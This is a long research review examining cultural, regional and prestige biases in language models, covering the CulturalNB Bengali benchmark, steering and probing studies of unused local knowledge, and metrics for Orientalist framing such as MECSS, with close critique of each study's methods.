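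*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prestige affects which papers newer models recommend. Eight models answered 250 requests to pick the best computer science paper on a topic from ten candidates. The researchers then swapped the authors, institutions, citation counts and journals or conferences between prestigious and obscure papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged. The recommendation changed 39.2% of the time overall, and 22% to 27% of the time for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

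Some of those changes are probably noise, since the models ran with their default randomness, but their direction is more informative. The most prestigious papers received 52.1% of recommendations when shown with their own details and 32.5% when shown with those of obscure papers. But when the researchers gave a middling paper false prestige, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it slightly less often than expected by chance.

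In a pilot with three small models, the venue mattered most and the authors' institution hardly at all. If that holds more widely, appearing in a journal with little standing may hurt a paper much more than having authors who work in Nairobi. The main indexes cover few African journals, so a preference for famous venues could produce a regional gap by itself.

The models' explanations showed little of this. After a strong instruction to ignore prestige, the share of explanations mentioning it fell from 31.6% to 7.6%, but the share of recommendations that changed with the swap fell only from 44.2% to 31.4%.

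### What carries over to assistants that search

Current assistants can search before they answer, so some of these results no longer describe what users get. An assistant with access to a bibliographic database can look up co-authors instead of recalling them. The error rates from early 2025 and the 48% of countries from a small model are also poor guides to a current assistant that can look up any university's website.

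The preference for prestige is more likely to persist, because an assistant that searches still has to choose from the results it gets. Jinadu and colleagues' test resembles that step and includes recent models, although it left out the search. The effect of language should persist too, because a question in Russian will tend to bring up Russian pages, which are more likely to mention Popov.

Search also affects which papers get credit. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven research agents found only 21% of the papers that experts had cited on a topic, and three newer agents tested later found at most 25%. Which papers an agent finds depends partly on whether it can open them. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), a test of five AI tools, warns that access may come to influence citation rates as more authors cite what such tools provide. That could help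 Latin American journals that are free to read and hurt print-only journals.

The best evidence on search and region concerns news. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) sent questions about 1,901 events from nine countries to three ordinary search engines and four models with web search. For users who asked from their own country in its main language, 41.3% of the search engines' news sources were domestic. The models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower, a representation ratio of roughly 0.7 to 0.9 relative to the search engines. For users who were abroad or asked in English, some models had a higher domestic share than the search engines and others had a lower one.

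The models tested were mostly small or ageing, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and findings about newspapers may not apply to journals. But the search engines' own share was already below half, and across the nine countries it generally rose with the number of websites registered in each country. A better model would still have to work with those search results.

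## Do models pass over local knowledge that they have?

Most pumpkins in Japan are green. GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when the question mentioned Japan. The model had learned the local fact but still gave the answer familiar in English-speaking countries when Japan wasn't mentioned. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, use this example to distinguish failing to learn a local fact from failing to use it.

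More local text would help a model that lacks local knowledge, while a model that has the knowledge but doesn't use it may only need a different prompt or different tuning. Researchers have two main ways to distinguish these failures. They can change the input by asking in another language, naming the country or supplying a passage that contains the answer. They can also look inside the model to see what information it holds and whether that information affects the answer.

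### 717 questions about Bengal

In *When English Rewrites Local Knowledge*, Hasan, Naswan and colleagues (2026) tried the first approach with CulturalNB, a set of 717 questions about Bengali history and culture. About a third of the questions came from books, a quarter from Wikipedia and an eighth from oral tradition. Bilingual annotators translated each question, its answer and a supporting passage into English by hand. They classed 444 items as local knowledge, 48 as contested and 225 as globally recognized.

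The researchers put every question to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked in Bangla and in English, first without the passage and then with it. The passage stated the answer or made it easy to infer. In every prompt, they told the model to answer from the cultural context of a Bengali community, so even the English questions came with a strong hint.

One question asks what weavers in Jugihati, in the Gopalganj district of Bangladesh, call their special *gamcha*, a handmade towel. The answer is "Buti gamcha", but GPT-5.4 answered "Jugihat gamcha" in both languages. The human judge treated this as global dominance, in which the model had replaced a local name with one that more people would understand. But the model's answer wasn't the name of a world-famous towel, so a simpler explanation is that it didn't know the local name and made one up from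 the words in the question.

The study has five measures:

- *Cross-lingual factual consistency* is the share of questions for which the Bangla and English answers make the same factual claim. A judge scores from 0 to 1 how far one claim follows from the other, and 0.8 counts as a match.
- *Language anchor bias* is the share of local and contested questions for which the English answer takes a globally dominant view and the Bangla answer does not.
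- The *global substitution rate* covers local and contested questions on which the model seems to lack the knowledge. It is the share of these for which the model gives a globally dominant answer and does not admit that it is unsure.
- The *institutional bias rate* is the share of answers whose explanation rests mainly on formal authorities, such as governments or scholars.
- *Epistemic perspective coverage* averages two scores: how many of the viewpoints listed by experts appear in the answer, and how close the weight it gives the global viewpoint is to the weight the experts gave it.

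The fourth measure is flawed because its formula counts every item, including the 52% for which the annotators named institutions as the proper source. The paper describes it as a test for items whose authority is local.

### The English answers look more global

Global substitution, the replacement of a local name, practice or account with a more widely known one, is the measure closest to the question of overridden knowledge. As a formula,

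$$\text{GSR} = \frac{\text{gaps the model filled with a global answer}}{\text{all gaps}}$$

where a gap is a local or contested question that the model seems unable to answer. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4-mini and Mistral Small 4, decided what counted as a gap and what counted as a global answer. The first three columns of figures below give the substitution rate according to GPT-5.4-mini, and the last two give the share of English answers in which it saw a gap.

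| Model | Bangla, no passage | English, no passage | English, with passage | English gaps, no passage | English gaps, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.213 | 0.430 | 0.605 | 0.435 | 0.519 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.322 | 0.616 | 0.788 | 0.446 | 0.513 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.319 | 0.613 | 0.721 | 0.512 | 0.604 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.344 | 0.773 | 0.807 | 0.577 | 0.586 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.320 | 0.717 | 0.757 | 0.513 | 0.584 |
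| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.398 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.551 | 0.591 |
| Mistral Large | 0.319 | 0.675 | 0.800 | 0.523 | 0.558 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.334 | 0.713 | 0.766 | 0.501 | 0.601 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.286 | 0.668 | 0.745 | 0.554 | 0.597 |

Without the passage, the rate was far higher in English than in Bangla for every model. With the Mistral judge, the rates were higher overall and differed less between the languages. GPT-5.4's rate was then 0.522 in Bangla and 0.694 in English, and Llama's was almost the same in both.

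Hasan and colleagues also expected the passage to show why models substitute global answers for local ones. If the only cause were a lack of local knowledge, supplying that knowledge should largely stop the substitution. Substitution rates stayed high in English, so they concluded that English prompts lead models to favour globally dominant accounts even when the local one is available.

### A result that is too strange

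However, the English rates, which were already high, rose for all nine models, according to GPT-5.4-mini. It is hard to see why giving a model the name "Buti gamcha" would make it more likely to write something else.

The rate can rise even when a passage helps the model, because the rate covers only the gaps that remain and the passage should close the easy ones. Suppose a model has 300 gaps and fills 150 of them with global answers, a rate of 50%. If the passage closes 200 gaps and the model fills 70 of the remaining 100 with global answers, the rate rises to 70% even though the number of substitutions falls from 150 to 70.

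The results in the paper's appendix rule this out. The judge found more gaps in English when the model had the passage, again for all nine models (last two columns of the table), and so did the Mistral judge. The share of all English answers that GPT-5.4-mini labeled globally dominant also rose for every model, while the same share in Bangla fell for every model. Part of the increase in gaps comes from models refusing to answer less often when they had a passage, since an honest refusal doesn't count as a gap. For most models, the drop in refusals is too small to explain the increase.

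A fault in the measurement is a much more likely explanation for these figures than models knowing less after they had just read the answer. The paper says that judges received the local evidence where applicable, but the instructions it prints for detecting gaps and global dominance include only the question and the model's response, not the passage or the correct answer. A judge unfamiliar with the Buti gamcha has to guess whether the name is real, and could easily mark a correct answer as an invention. Unfamiliar names may look more suspicious in English spelling than in Bangla, which would help explain why the figures moved in different directions in the two languages, but nobody has tested this.

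The definitions cause a second problem. The instructions list "global substitution" as a sign that a model lacks knowledge, so the judge should record a gap even when the model knows the local answer but gives a global one. The substitution rate therefore can't distinguish missing knowledge from knowledge the model has but doesn't use.

The difference between the languages holds despite these objections, at least as a description. Both judges rated English answers as more global than Bangla ones for nearly every model, with and without the passage. But the judges could see which language an answer was in. They may have rated an English answer as more global because it explains a *gamcha* to outsiders, or simply because it is in English. Translating the Bangla answers into English and scoring them again would show how much of the difference lies in the content.

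This is therefore weak evidence that the models passed over knowledge they had. A better test would have been to score the answers against the reference answers the researchers already had.

### What the human judge saw

A bilingual evaluator also scored answers from two models, but only the Bangla answers they gave without the passage. No human checked the English answers, which the main claim depends on.

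| Substitution rate in Bangla | GPT-5.4-mini | Mistral | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.322 | 0.567 | 0.632 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.213 | 0.522 | 0.745 |

The human found much more substitution than GPT-5.4-mini did and ranked the two models in the opposite order. GPT-5.4-mini was the most lenient towards the larger model from its own family. The three judges agreed fairly well on how often the models lacked knowledge (30% to 37%).

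The human and the LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, seem to have had different ideas of what a globally dominant answer is. The human found gaps in 37.1% of GPT-5.4's answers and substitution in 74.5% of those gaps. The product, 27.6%, is exactly the share of all answers that the human called globally dominant, and Claude's figures match in the same way. So the human apparently used the label only when a global answer filled a gap in the model's knowledge. GPT-5.4-mini called 30.8% of GPT-5.4's answers globally dominant but seems to have considered most of these well informed, so it was probably judging mainly how they presented the information.

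### Romanian history in four languages

Prompting a model in a different language can also elicit a rival national account. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran, 2025) tested 13 models on 14 statements about disputed history, in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. One statement was that Transylvania's population was mostly Romanian in 1918. Another was that Romanized people and their language and culture survived in the Roman province of Dacia after the Romans withdrew. The models had to answer yes or no, then rate their agreement from 1 to 10, then write a short essay.

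The language made almost no difference on some subjects, such as the Antonescu regime's responsibility for the Holocaust in Romania, but a large difference on others. Only 38% of the Hungarian answers about Transylvania's population matched the overall majority view, and only 31% of the Russian answers about Dacia did. The largest differences from the Romanian answers were in Hungarian, not English, and Hungarian brought out Hungary's side of a dispute with Romania. This counts against the simple view that local languages bring out local knowledge and English suppresses it.

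A model that reliably says yes in Romanian and no in Hungarian has presumably learned something of both accounts, but many of these answers were not reliable. When the researchers asked the same question four times in the same language, all four yes-or-no answers agreed in only 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian, so a single pair of conflicting answers may be due to chance. The ratings also often contradicted the yes-or-no answers, much as the country rankings changed with the answer scale in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

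Some of the statements have no settled answer. One example is the claim that many of modern Romania's faults are due to the Phanariots, the Greek elite who governed Wallachia and Moldavia for the Ottomans in the eighteenth century. A model that gives inconsistent answers about this claim is not necessarily passing over knowledge it has.

Changing the prompt's language is also a crude test of a model's knowledge, because the model may have a fact and be unable to express it in that language. Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) found in *Do You Know About My Nation?* that models often had more knowledge of China, India and Japan than of Germany or Spain, yet performed poorly in Chinese and Hindi. A model may therefore have a fact even if it answers wrongly in Hindi, and a correct answer in English doesn't show that an Indian user asking in Hindi would get it.

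### One cue can be enough

Units of measurement make a cleaner test, because every country has standard ones and any large model has been trained on them all. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, wrote conversations with hints about where a user lived, such as the name of a French shop or the format of a phone number. Each conversation ended with a question about a picture, for instance what temperature it showed. The answer should be in Celsius for a French user and in Fahrenheit for an American.

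The best models in each family could name the user's country about 80% of the time after one hint and almost always after two. Their choice of units improved much more slowly. When told to work out the user's background before answering, the larger models nearly closed this gap, so they already had the information about the user's country and its units but had not connected the two.

The models' defaults did not all match one country. With no hints, the models that guessed a nationality most often guessed American, but they preferred metric units, which the United States mostly doesn't use.

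Veselovsky and colleagues ran a similar comparison with names, cities and cultural facts. Models chose between an American answer and a local one, with or without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". For most models and languages, performance was more than ten percentage points better in English with the sentence than in the local language without it. Adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish, removed most of the difference.

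These figures partly reflect the type of question. If someone asks which name is common "here" without saying where, the model lacks a location more than cultural understanding. In Gemma 2 9B, the sentence raised the share of local answers about cities from 43% to 100%. On CulturalBench, a set of questions about customs, it raised the share only from 75% to 86%.

### Reading a model's activations

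A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and the last layer's activations determine the next word. A linear probe is a small separate program that tries to predict some property of the text from the activations at one layer. For nationality, it could compute

$$P(\text{British}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

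where $h$ is the list of activations and the probe learns the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from labelled examples. If it then predicts well on new examples, the activations contain information about nationality.

Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, used this method on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. They had it write 270 introductions to research articles, half as a British academic or student and half as a Chinese one. They averaged the activations over each text and trained a probe at each of the model's 35 layers. The layer 18 probe identified the nationality correctly 96.8% of the time in cross-validation, in which a probe is tested on texts it did not train on. It also correctly classified all 54 texts in a separate test set.

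When the researchers shuffled the nationality labels, the probe's accuracy fell to 50%, so it was not just memorizing. A classifier that saw only the words of the finished texts did no better than chance. They also found no significant differences in grammar or style across the full texts. Hedging words, for example, appeared in 6.6% of the British sentences and 8.3% of the Chinese ones.

The probe may have detected only a trace of the prompt, which had told the model which nationality to adopt. Each new token's activations draw on everything before it, including that instruction. The result is good evidence that nationality was readable from the activations, but it is little evidence of a hidden cultural bias or of what the model had learned about British or Chinese scholarship.

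### Why readable information may not be used

A probe can find a pattern in a model's activations that no later layer uses. Because the probe is trained separately from the model, its success shows only that the pattern can be extracted from the activations. The model's next step may depend on different activations. Jackson and colleagues make this point and do not claim that the nationality signal affected the writing.

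To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change its activations and see whether the output changes. The model had been using the nationality signal if removing it made the texts less British or less Chinese, but not if every text stayed the same.

### Do models route everything through English?

One explanation for global answers is that a model handles every language through English. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) tested this with the "logit lens", which applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into words to those of a middle layer. This shows roughly what the model would write if it stopped at that layer.

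When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, its middle layers produced "water", "lake" and "sun" before it wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. Small grammatical words such as *du* mostly did not pass through English. How often words passed through English varied a lot between models. When the models wrote Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared first for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B and 41% in Aya 23, which was trained on 23 languages.

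Reading the layers has the same weakness as a probe, so the researchers also pushed the activations towards a topic, such as animals, while the model wrote in a language other than English. Pushes calculated from English sentences generally worked better than those calculated from sentences in the language the model was writing. This is decent evidence that English has a causal role in choosing the content words.

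However, a model can pass through an English word without adopting an English-speaking country's facts. It can go through "pumpkin" on the way to Japanese and still describe the pumpkin as green. In the same study, the models stored capital cities in much the same layers whatever the language, and blending the English and Dutch activations for a fact mostly preserved the right answer. A shared store of facts could help speakers of small languages by giving them access to what a model learned in other languages. The study tested Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, so it can't show what happens to a word like *gamcha*, which has no exact English equivalent.

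### Steering towards the local answer

The same kind of push, known as steering, can test for unused local knowledge. Veselovsky and colleagues recorded the activations of Gemma 2 9B for prompts with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" and for the same prompts without it. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with country}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}$$

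They then gave the model a question that did not name a country and added $\alpha v$ to its activations at one layer, where $\alpha$ scales the vector. The table shows how often the model chose the local answer. Guessing would give 0.5. The "borrowed" vector is the average of the vectors for the *other* countries, so the borrowed vector for Bangladesh uses no Bangladeshi prompts.

| Country | Local language only | Borrowed vector | Own vector | Country named in prompt |
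|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 0.621 | 0.684 | 0.777 | 0.883 |
| France | 0.597 | 0.638 | 0.672 | 0.895 |
| Russia | 0.551 | 0.691 | 0.744 | 0.858 |
| Turkey | 0.560 | 0.678 | 0.701 | 0.913 |

The borrowed vector gives the smallest improvement but is the most informative, because it can't have supplied any facts about Bangladesh. The model must already have had the knowledge it needed to choose more Bangladeshi answers. A vector might only push the model away from the American option, which would leave the local one. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with options from several cultures and found a similar improvement.

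Steering may also avoid a drawback of naming the country in the prompt, which made the models' short stories more alike and, according to an LLM judge, more stereotyped. Steered stories were more varied and less stereotyped. No readers from the countries concerned checked the stories.

Other attempts have had smaller effects. In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, Floro and Benedetto (2026) studied eight models and located two or three components in each that help link a cultural item to its group. They estimate that the models contain three to six times more knowledge of these links than they use, but strengthening the components improved accuracy by only one to three percentage points.

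### When a false claim displaces a known custom

The best causal evidence comes from *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026). It uses the Cultural Atlas, an Australian reference site, to build 9,261 everyday situations set in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. According to the Atlas, the host should put it aside and open it later.

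Three open models gave advice on these situations. When the prompt named no country, their advice fitted the customs of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country reduced the gap to between 7 and 9 points. Most of the gap therefore came from the models defaulting to the customs of English-speaking countries. Missing knowledge is one possible cause of the remainder. The models' activations also fit the explanation of an English-speaking default, since naming the United States changed them less than naming any other country did.

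The researchers then added a false statement to the prompt, for example that people in Indonesia open gifts immediately. Gemma 3 12B had given the right advice in many situations when the prompt named only the country. With the false statement added, it gave the right advice in just 17.6% of those situations. To test whether the statement had erased the model's knowledge or only displaced it, the researchers blocked the connections through which the statement could influence the answer. The right advice returned in 85.7% of cases. In situations that Gemma had got wrong from the start, blocking the connections raised the share of right advice only from 7.0% to 25.8%. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

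This is clear evidence that a model had knowledge it did not use, but the cause was a false statement in the prompt, so it doesn't show that global knowledge overrides local knowledge in ordinary questions. All three models were most likely to accept a false custom when the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs. In that case, they gave the right advice at most 7.5% of the time. When an assistant searches, a colonial-era travel book in the results could similarly displace better knowledge that the model already has.

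### When there is nothing to recover

Steering and blocking can only bring out what a model has learned, which differs between cultures. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) found that steering brought out rarer local concepts than prompting did, but not equally for every culture. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), which traced knowledge of mythology in 18 open models, describes two ways a model can fail. It may represent the local answer clearly but suppress it at the last step, or it may have mixed up a poorly documented culture with a dominant one. Both can happen in the same model, but there is less local knowledge to recover in the second case.

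For Igbo, one of Nigeria's largest languages, models may lack the local knowledge. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), GPT-4o mini chose the right option for 87.0% of multiple-choice questions but gave a fully correct explanation in only 2.3% of its open answers. Most of the models tested did no better in English than in Igbo, and the study concludes that they had not learned Igbo culture in any language. The multiple-choice score leaves some doubt about that conclusion, because a model can recognize an answer that it can't produce, but it can also choose correctly by ruling out implausible options.

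Demonstrations that models leave knowledge unused mostly concern things that many people have written about, such as units, common names and national etiquette. Nobody has shown the same for the knowledge of a single village or craft. A simple first test for the Buti gamcha would be to ask GPT-5.4 to pick the real name from several equally plausible invented ones, and to repeat this for a few hundred similar items. If it chose the real names no more often than chance, there would be no sign of local knowledge for English to override.

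## How can framing be measured in free text and images?

An answer can get every fact right and still leave out who did what. These two invented sentences about Egypt are both accurate and polite: "Unrest broke out in 1919, and Britain granted independence in 1922", and "Egyptians went on strike in 1919, and Britain gave up its protectorate in 1922." However, the first doesn't identify who took part in the unrest, and it presents only Britain as making a decision. Both would pass a test of local facts such as CulturalNB. To measure framing, researchers need features that different readers would mark in the same way, and some idea of how a fair text would score.

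### What Said looked for

In *Orientalism* (1978), the Palestinian-American literary critic Edward Said argued that European scholars, novelists and officials had built up a shared way of describing "the Orient" that made European rule seem natural, and that a writer could use it without disliking the people it described. One of his first examples is a 1910 speech in which the British politician Arthur Balfour defended the occupation of Egypt. Balfour praised Egypt's ancient civilization, but also told Parliament that the British knew it better than they knew any other country's. He then explained what was good for the Egyptians without thinking to ask them.

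Coders can mark several of the patterns Said described. He thought Orientalist writers assumed that the whole region "hung together in some profoundly organic way", so a coder can mark phrases such as "the Arab mind". He thought they described the Orient as something acted upon, so a coder can note the subject of each verb. Admiring descriptions count too, because making a place seem enchanting can put it outside ordinary explanation as easily as insulting it can. Said also cared about what texts leave out. This is harder to code because any text omits almost everything, so a coder has to decide beforehand what a good answer would include.

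Framing also includes the viewpoint a text is written from. *InsideOut* (2025) considers a model biased if, by default, it writes about certain cultures as an insider and about others as an outsider.

### Counting who acts

Agency is the easiest of these features to count. Researchers who study reference letters distinguish "agentic" sentences, in which someone leads or decides, from "communal" ones, in which someone helps or cares for others. Early studies classified sentences by searching for words on a list. In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) found that this method classified only 46.65% of sentences correctly, about as well as random guessing, because a sentence can show someone in charge without using any listed word.

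They built a better tool by having GPT-3.5 rewrite sentences from biographies in an agentic and a communal version. Two native English speakers checked the results, and a small language model trained on them reached 91.69% accuracy. For each group of people, Wan and Chang then calculated

$$\text{gap} = \%\,\text{agentic sentences} - \%\,\text{communal sentences}$$

and used the variance of the gaps across groups as the bias score. If a model's letters are 70% agentic and 30% communal for one group, and 55% and 45% for another, the gaps are 40 and 10 points. In professor reviews by ChatGPT and Llama 3, Black professors had the lowest agency, especially Black women.

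Unusually, Wan and Chang also compared the models with human writing. The difference between men and women was larger in the models' biographies and professor reviews than in human ones. They found no large public collection of human-written reference letters, so they instead used letters that a language model had written from fuller biographies. The models are now old. The 91.69% accuracy applies to sentences that GPT-3.5 wrote to be clearly one type or the other, so accuracy on ordinary prose could be lower.

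The method would need changes before it could be very useful for studying colonial history. An Inuk who "helped" Charles Francis Hall sounds communal, even if his knowledge determined where Hall searched. Sometimes people had little choice, and an honest account of how Leopold II's agents forced Congolese villagers to collect rubber has to make the villagers the object of some verbs. A text that always shows colonized people as cheerful and active would score well on agency but be false. A count of active verbs therefore needs a historical baseline for each event.

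### Seven marks for Orientalism

Shahid (2026), in *Computational Orientalism*, tried to measure much more of Said's theory at once. The Middle East Cultural Sensitivity Score, or MECSS, gives a conversation seven marks from 0, where a pattern is absent, to 3, where it organizes the whole response. The final score is their average:

$$\text{MECSS} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_7}{7}$$

Despite the name, a higher score is worse. Some of the seven ideas come mainly from scholars other than Said. The mark for placing a society in an earlier time draws on the anthropologist Johannes Fabian, and the one for treating European theory as universal draws on the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty.

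Shahid wrote 140 English prompts on themes such as threat, power and change over time. Some asked directly about the Middle East, some compared it with the West, and some invited the model to question its own assumptions. Each prompt had three follow-up questions. GPT-4 and Falcon3-7B, a small model from Abu Dhabi, each answered all 140 prompts between October 2024 and January 2025, producing 280 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored the conversations with a detailed codebook and had to cite evidence from the text for every score.

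| Dimension | What the scorer looks for | GPT-4 | Falcon3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | "The Arab world" as a single unit | 1.77 | 2.44 |
| Agency gap | Change that happens to people in the region | 1.52 | 2.48 |
| Epistemic center | Western theories presented as plain analysis | 2.49 | 2.58 |
| Intelligibility asymmetry | "Tribal loyalties" there, "partisan polarization" in the West | 1.89 | 2.26 |
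| Temporal asymmetry | "Not yet ready for" something the West already has | 1.62 | 2.23 |
| Exoticization | Mystery and romance, or sheer deficiency | 1.04 | 1.63 |
| Legitimacy and authority | "Regime" or "strongman", with no look at support at home | 1.77 | 1.64 |
| **MECSS** | | **1.73** | **2.18** |

Falcon scored worse on 104 of the 140 prompts and GPT-4 on 21, with the rest nearly equal.

Individual conversations show what affects the scores. In response to a prompt about whose experience disappears when people generalize about a region, GPT-4 named Kurds, Yazidis, Bahá'ís and Berbers, discussed "Orientalist views", and scored 0 on all seven dimensions. Falcon wrote about "Middle Eastern societies" throughout and scored 2.71.

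Another prompt asked how people frame citizens' political contributions in Middle Eastern and Western contexts. This time GPT-4 scored 2.57 and Falcon 0.43. GPT-4 described political participation in the Middle East as "restricted", "state-controlled" and "closely monitored", while Falcon described citizens who resisted outside threats and argued from religious and national principles.

MECSS does not separately check whether a description is true, so it can score an accurate account of repression worse than one that plays it down. This matters because several governments in the region do restrict and monitor political participation. The prompt also asked about "Middle Eastern and Western contexts", which invites the model to generalize. Asking about Jordan and Portugal instead would show how much the model generalizes on its own.

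### Disclaimers that change nothing

Shahid counts conversations in which a model disclaims a generalization and then makes it anyway, a pattern Shahid calls "Said-washing". A typical answer acknowledges the enormous diversity of the Middle East, then explains what "Middle Eastern societies" are like. Shahid found this pattern in 123 of GPT-4's 140 conversations (87.9%) and 88 of Falcon's (62.9%). Tests of sentiment or stereotypes might count such a disclaimer as a sign of sensitivity, though Shahid did not run any on these conversations.

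Human readers have noticed the same habit. For *Insidious by Design*, Sioux McKenna and Nompilo Tshuma, who work at South African universities, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot to explain the difference between the "developed" and the "underdeveloped" world. The question again supplied the vocabulary, and all four began with a caveat about the terms. ChatGPT called such terms "problematic" but used them for the rest of its answer. After its caveat, Copilot gave a table contrasting "strong, diversified, industrialized economies" with weak agricultural ones.

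The 87.9% figure is less informative than it looks. Claude put only 11 of GPT-4's conversations in the lowest band of the scale, so almost any disclaimer would appear in a conversation that Claude had marked down for something. The flag may therefore mostly reflect how often GPT-4 writes disclaimers. The share of disclaimers that had no effect on the explanation after them would be more useful.

A caveat followed by a generalization is also often good writing. Nobody can summarize the politics of several hundred million people without generalizing, and a careful writer admits it. The fault is to concede that the region has no single culture and then blame a war on its culture. Shahid's codebook includes this subtle distinction, but nobody has checked whether Claude can apply it reliably. One test would be to give Claude pairs of answers with identical analysis, one with the disclaimer and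 one without. If the seven marks changed, Claude would be reacting to the disclaimer.

GPT-4 did not respond to criticism much better. Claude judged that 125 of GPT-4's conversations ended with a real challenge to the model's framing, and that GPT-4 revised the framing in only 24 of them. It usually added more caveats and kept the original analysis. Shahid suspects that post-training rewards disclaimers and penalizes slurs without changing the underlying framing. That is plausible, but testing it would require scoring the same model before and after post-training.

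### The models or the scorer?

No other person scored the conversations. Shahid and Claude both scored 20 pilot conversations, and Shahid revised the codebook until they more or less agreed, which fits the scorer to one researcher's judgement. The usual check is to have independent coders score the same texts and calculate Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often two coders agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose each coder gives the top mark to 60% of the conversations. They would agree on whether to give it $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time even if they marked at random, so an agreement rate of 76%, which sounds decent, gives a kappa of only 0.5. Shahid computed no kappa and names this as a primary limitation.

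Shahid considers whether Claude might favour GPT-4 because both come from American companies, and argues that GPT-4's better score is evidence against this. This is backwards, because favouritism would produce a better score for GPT-4. There may have been no favouritism, but the result can't rule it out.

The comparison between the models is weak for other reasons, too. Falcon is much smaller than GPT-4, and small models tend to write flatter prose with fewer qualifications, which the codebook penalizes. Shahid acknowledges this and proposes running a Western model of similar size, such as Llama 3 8B. The models also didn't have the same conversations, because the follow-up questions depended on their earlier answers.

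Shahid therefore puts most trust in a result that both models share, their high marks for treating Western frameworks as universal. The models' marks hardly differ here, so there is little difference for size to explain. But a scorer that marks everything high would produce the same result. Claude, the scorer, did not give every conversation a 3. It gave that top mark on this dimension to 82 of GPT-4's conversations and 90 of Falcon's, and it gave zeros to the conversation about generalizing. However, that conversation was explicitly about Orientalism, so GPT-4 may have earned its zeros by using the right vocabulary.

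In GPT-4's results, this dimension also correlates with the other six (0.44 to 0.79). Shahid takes this as a sign that it unifies the whole pattern. But the same correlations would also appear if a scorer formed one general impression and let it influence all seven scores.

Scoring texts whose framing is already known would show whether the scorer marks everything high. Researchers could mix essays by scholars who reason from Arabic or Persian traditions with reports by colonial officials, hide where each text came from, and have Claude score them all. If the essays also scored about 2.5, the models' scores would mean very little. If the essays scored close to 0 and the reports close to 3, Shahid's finding would be much stronger.

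It would still be unclear whether the models treat the Middle East differently from anywhere else. An answer about French elections also uses Western political science without mentioning that it is one tradition among several. Running the same prompts about southern Europe would show whether the high marks are specific to the Middle East or reflect how language models write about politics in general. Shahid defines an index of asymmetry between the two regions for the prompts that compare them, but reports no figures for it in the results section.

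### Who has plans for January?

Close reading doesn't require an LLM judge, and it can find patterns that nobody put in a codebook. McKenna and Tshuma gave the same four chatbots twelve names used in South Africa, including their own, and two story openings. The character either gets out of bed or collects a matric certificate, the South African school-leaving qualification. The chatbots wrote 96 stories and also answered questions about development, adding 16 responses for a total of 112.

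The stories were warm and often well written, but characters with Black African names tended to live in townships or on the edges of cities, short of money and supported by their families' sacrifices. The fathers of the Black men were often dead or missing. Characters with Afrikaner names had places at university. In ChatGPT's stories, Mthokozisi Sithole keeps a notebook of goals that "sometimes felt impossibly big", while Schalk plans to call his teachers tomorrow, register in January and join the engineering society in February.

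Some difference in circumstances between Black and white South African characters would match the real world, since Black South Africans are on average much poorer. But a model can still stereotype people by giving every character the average circumstances of their group, and it would be hard to defend outputs in which no character named Mthokozisi ever gets the bursary.

The quoted pairs don't quite establish that. Mthokozisi straightens his sheets and Schalk celebrates his results, so their stories seem to come from different openings, and a story about exam results naturally contains more plans. All three Afrikaner names are men's names. McKenna and Tshuma found that men in general got plans while women got feelings, so comparing Schalk with a woman called Nompilo mixes race with gender. With only one story for each combination of name, opening and chatbot, chance could also explain much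 of the difference.

A larger test could fix most of this at low cost. It would use the same opening for every name, include men and women in every group, and generate perhaps fifty stories for each. Coders would count concrete plans after the names had been removed from the stories.

It would also have to control what information the chatbot has about the user. ChatGPT first placed a character named "Sioux McKenna" in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When the real McKenna logged in to her own account and tried again, ChatGPT made the character a higher education researcher in Makhanda, like her.

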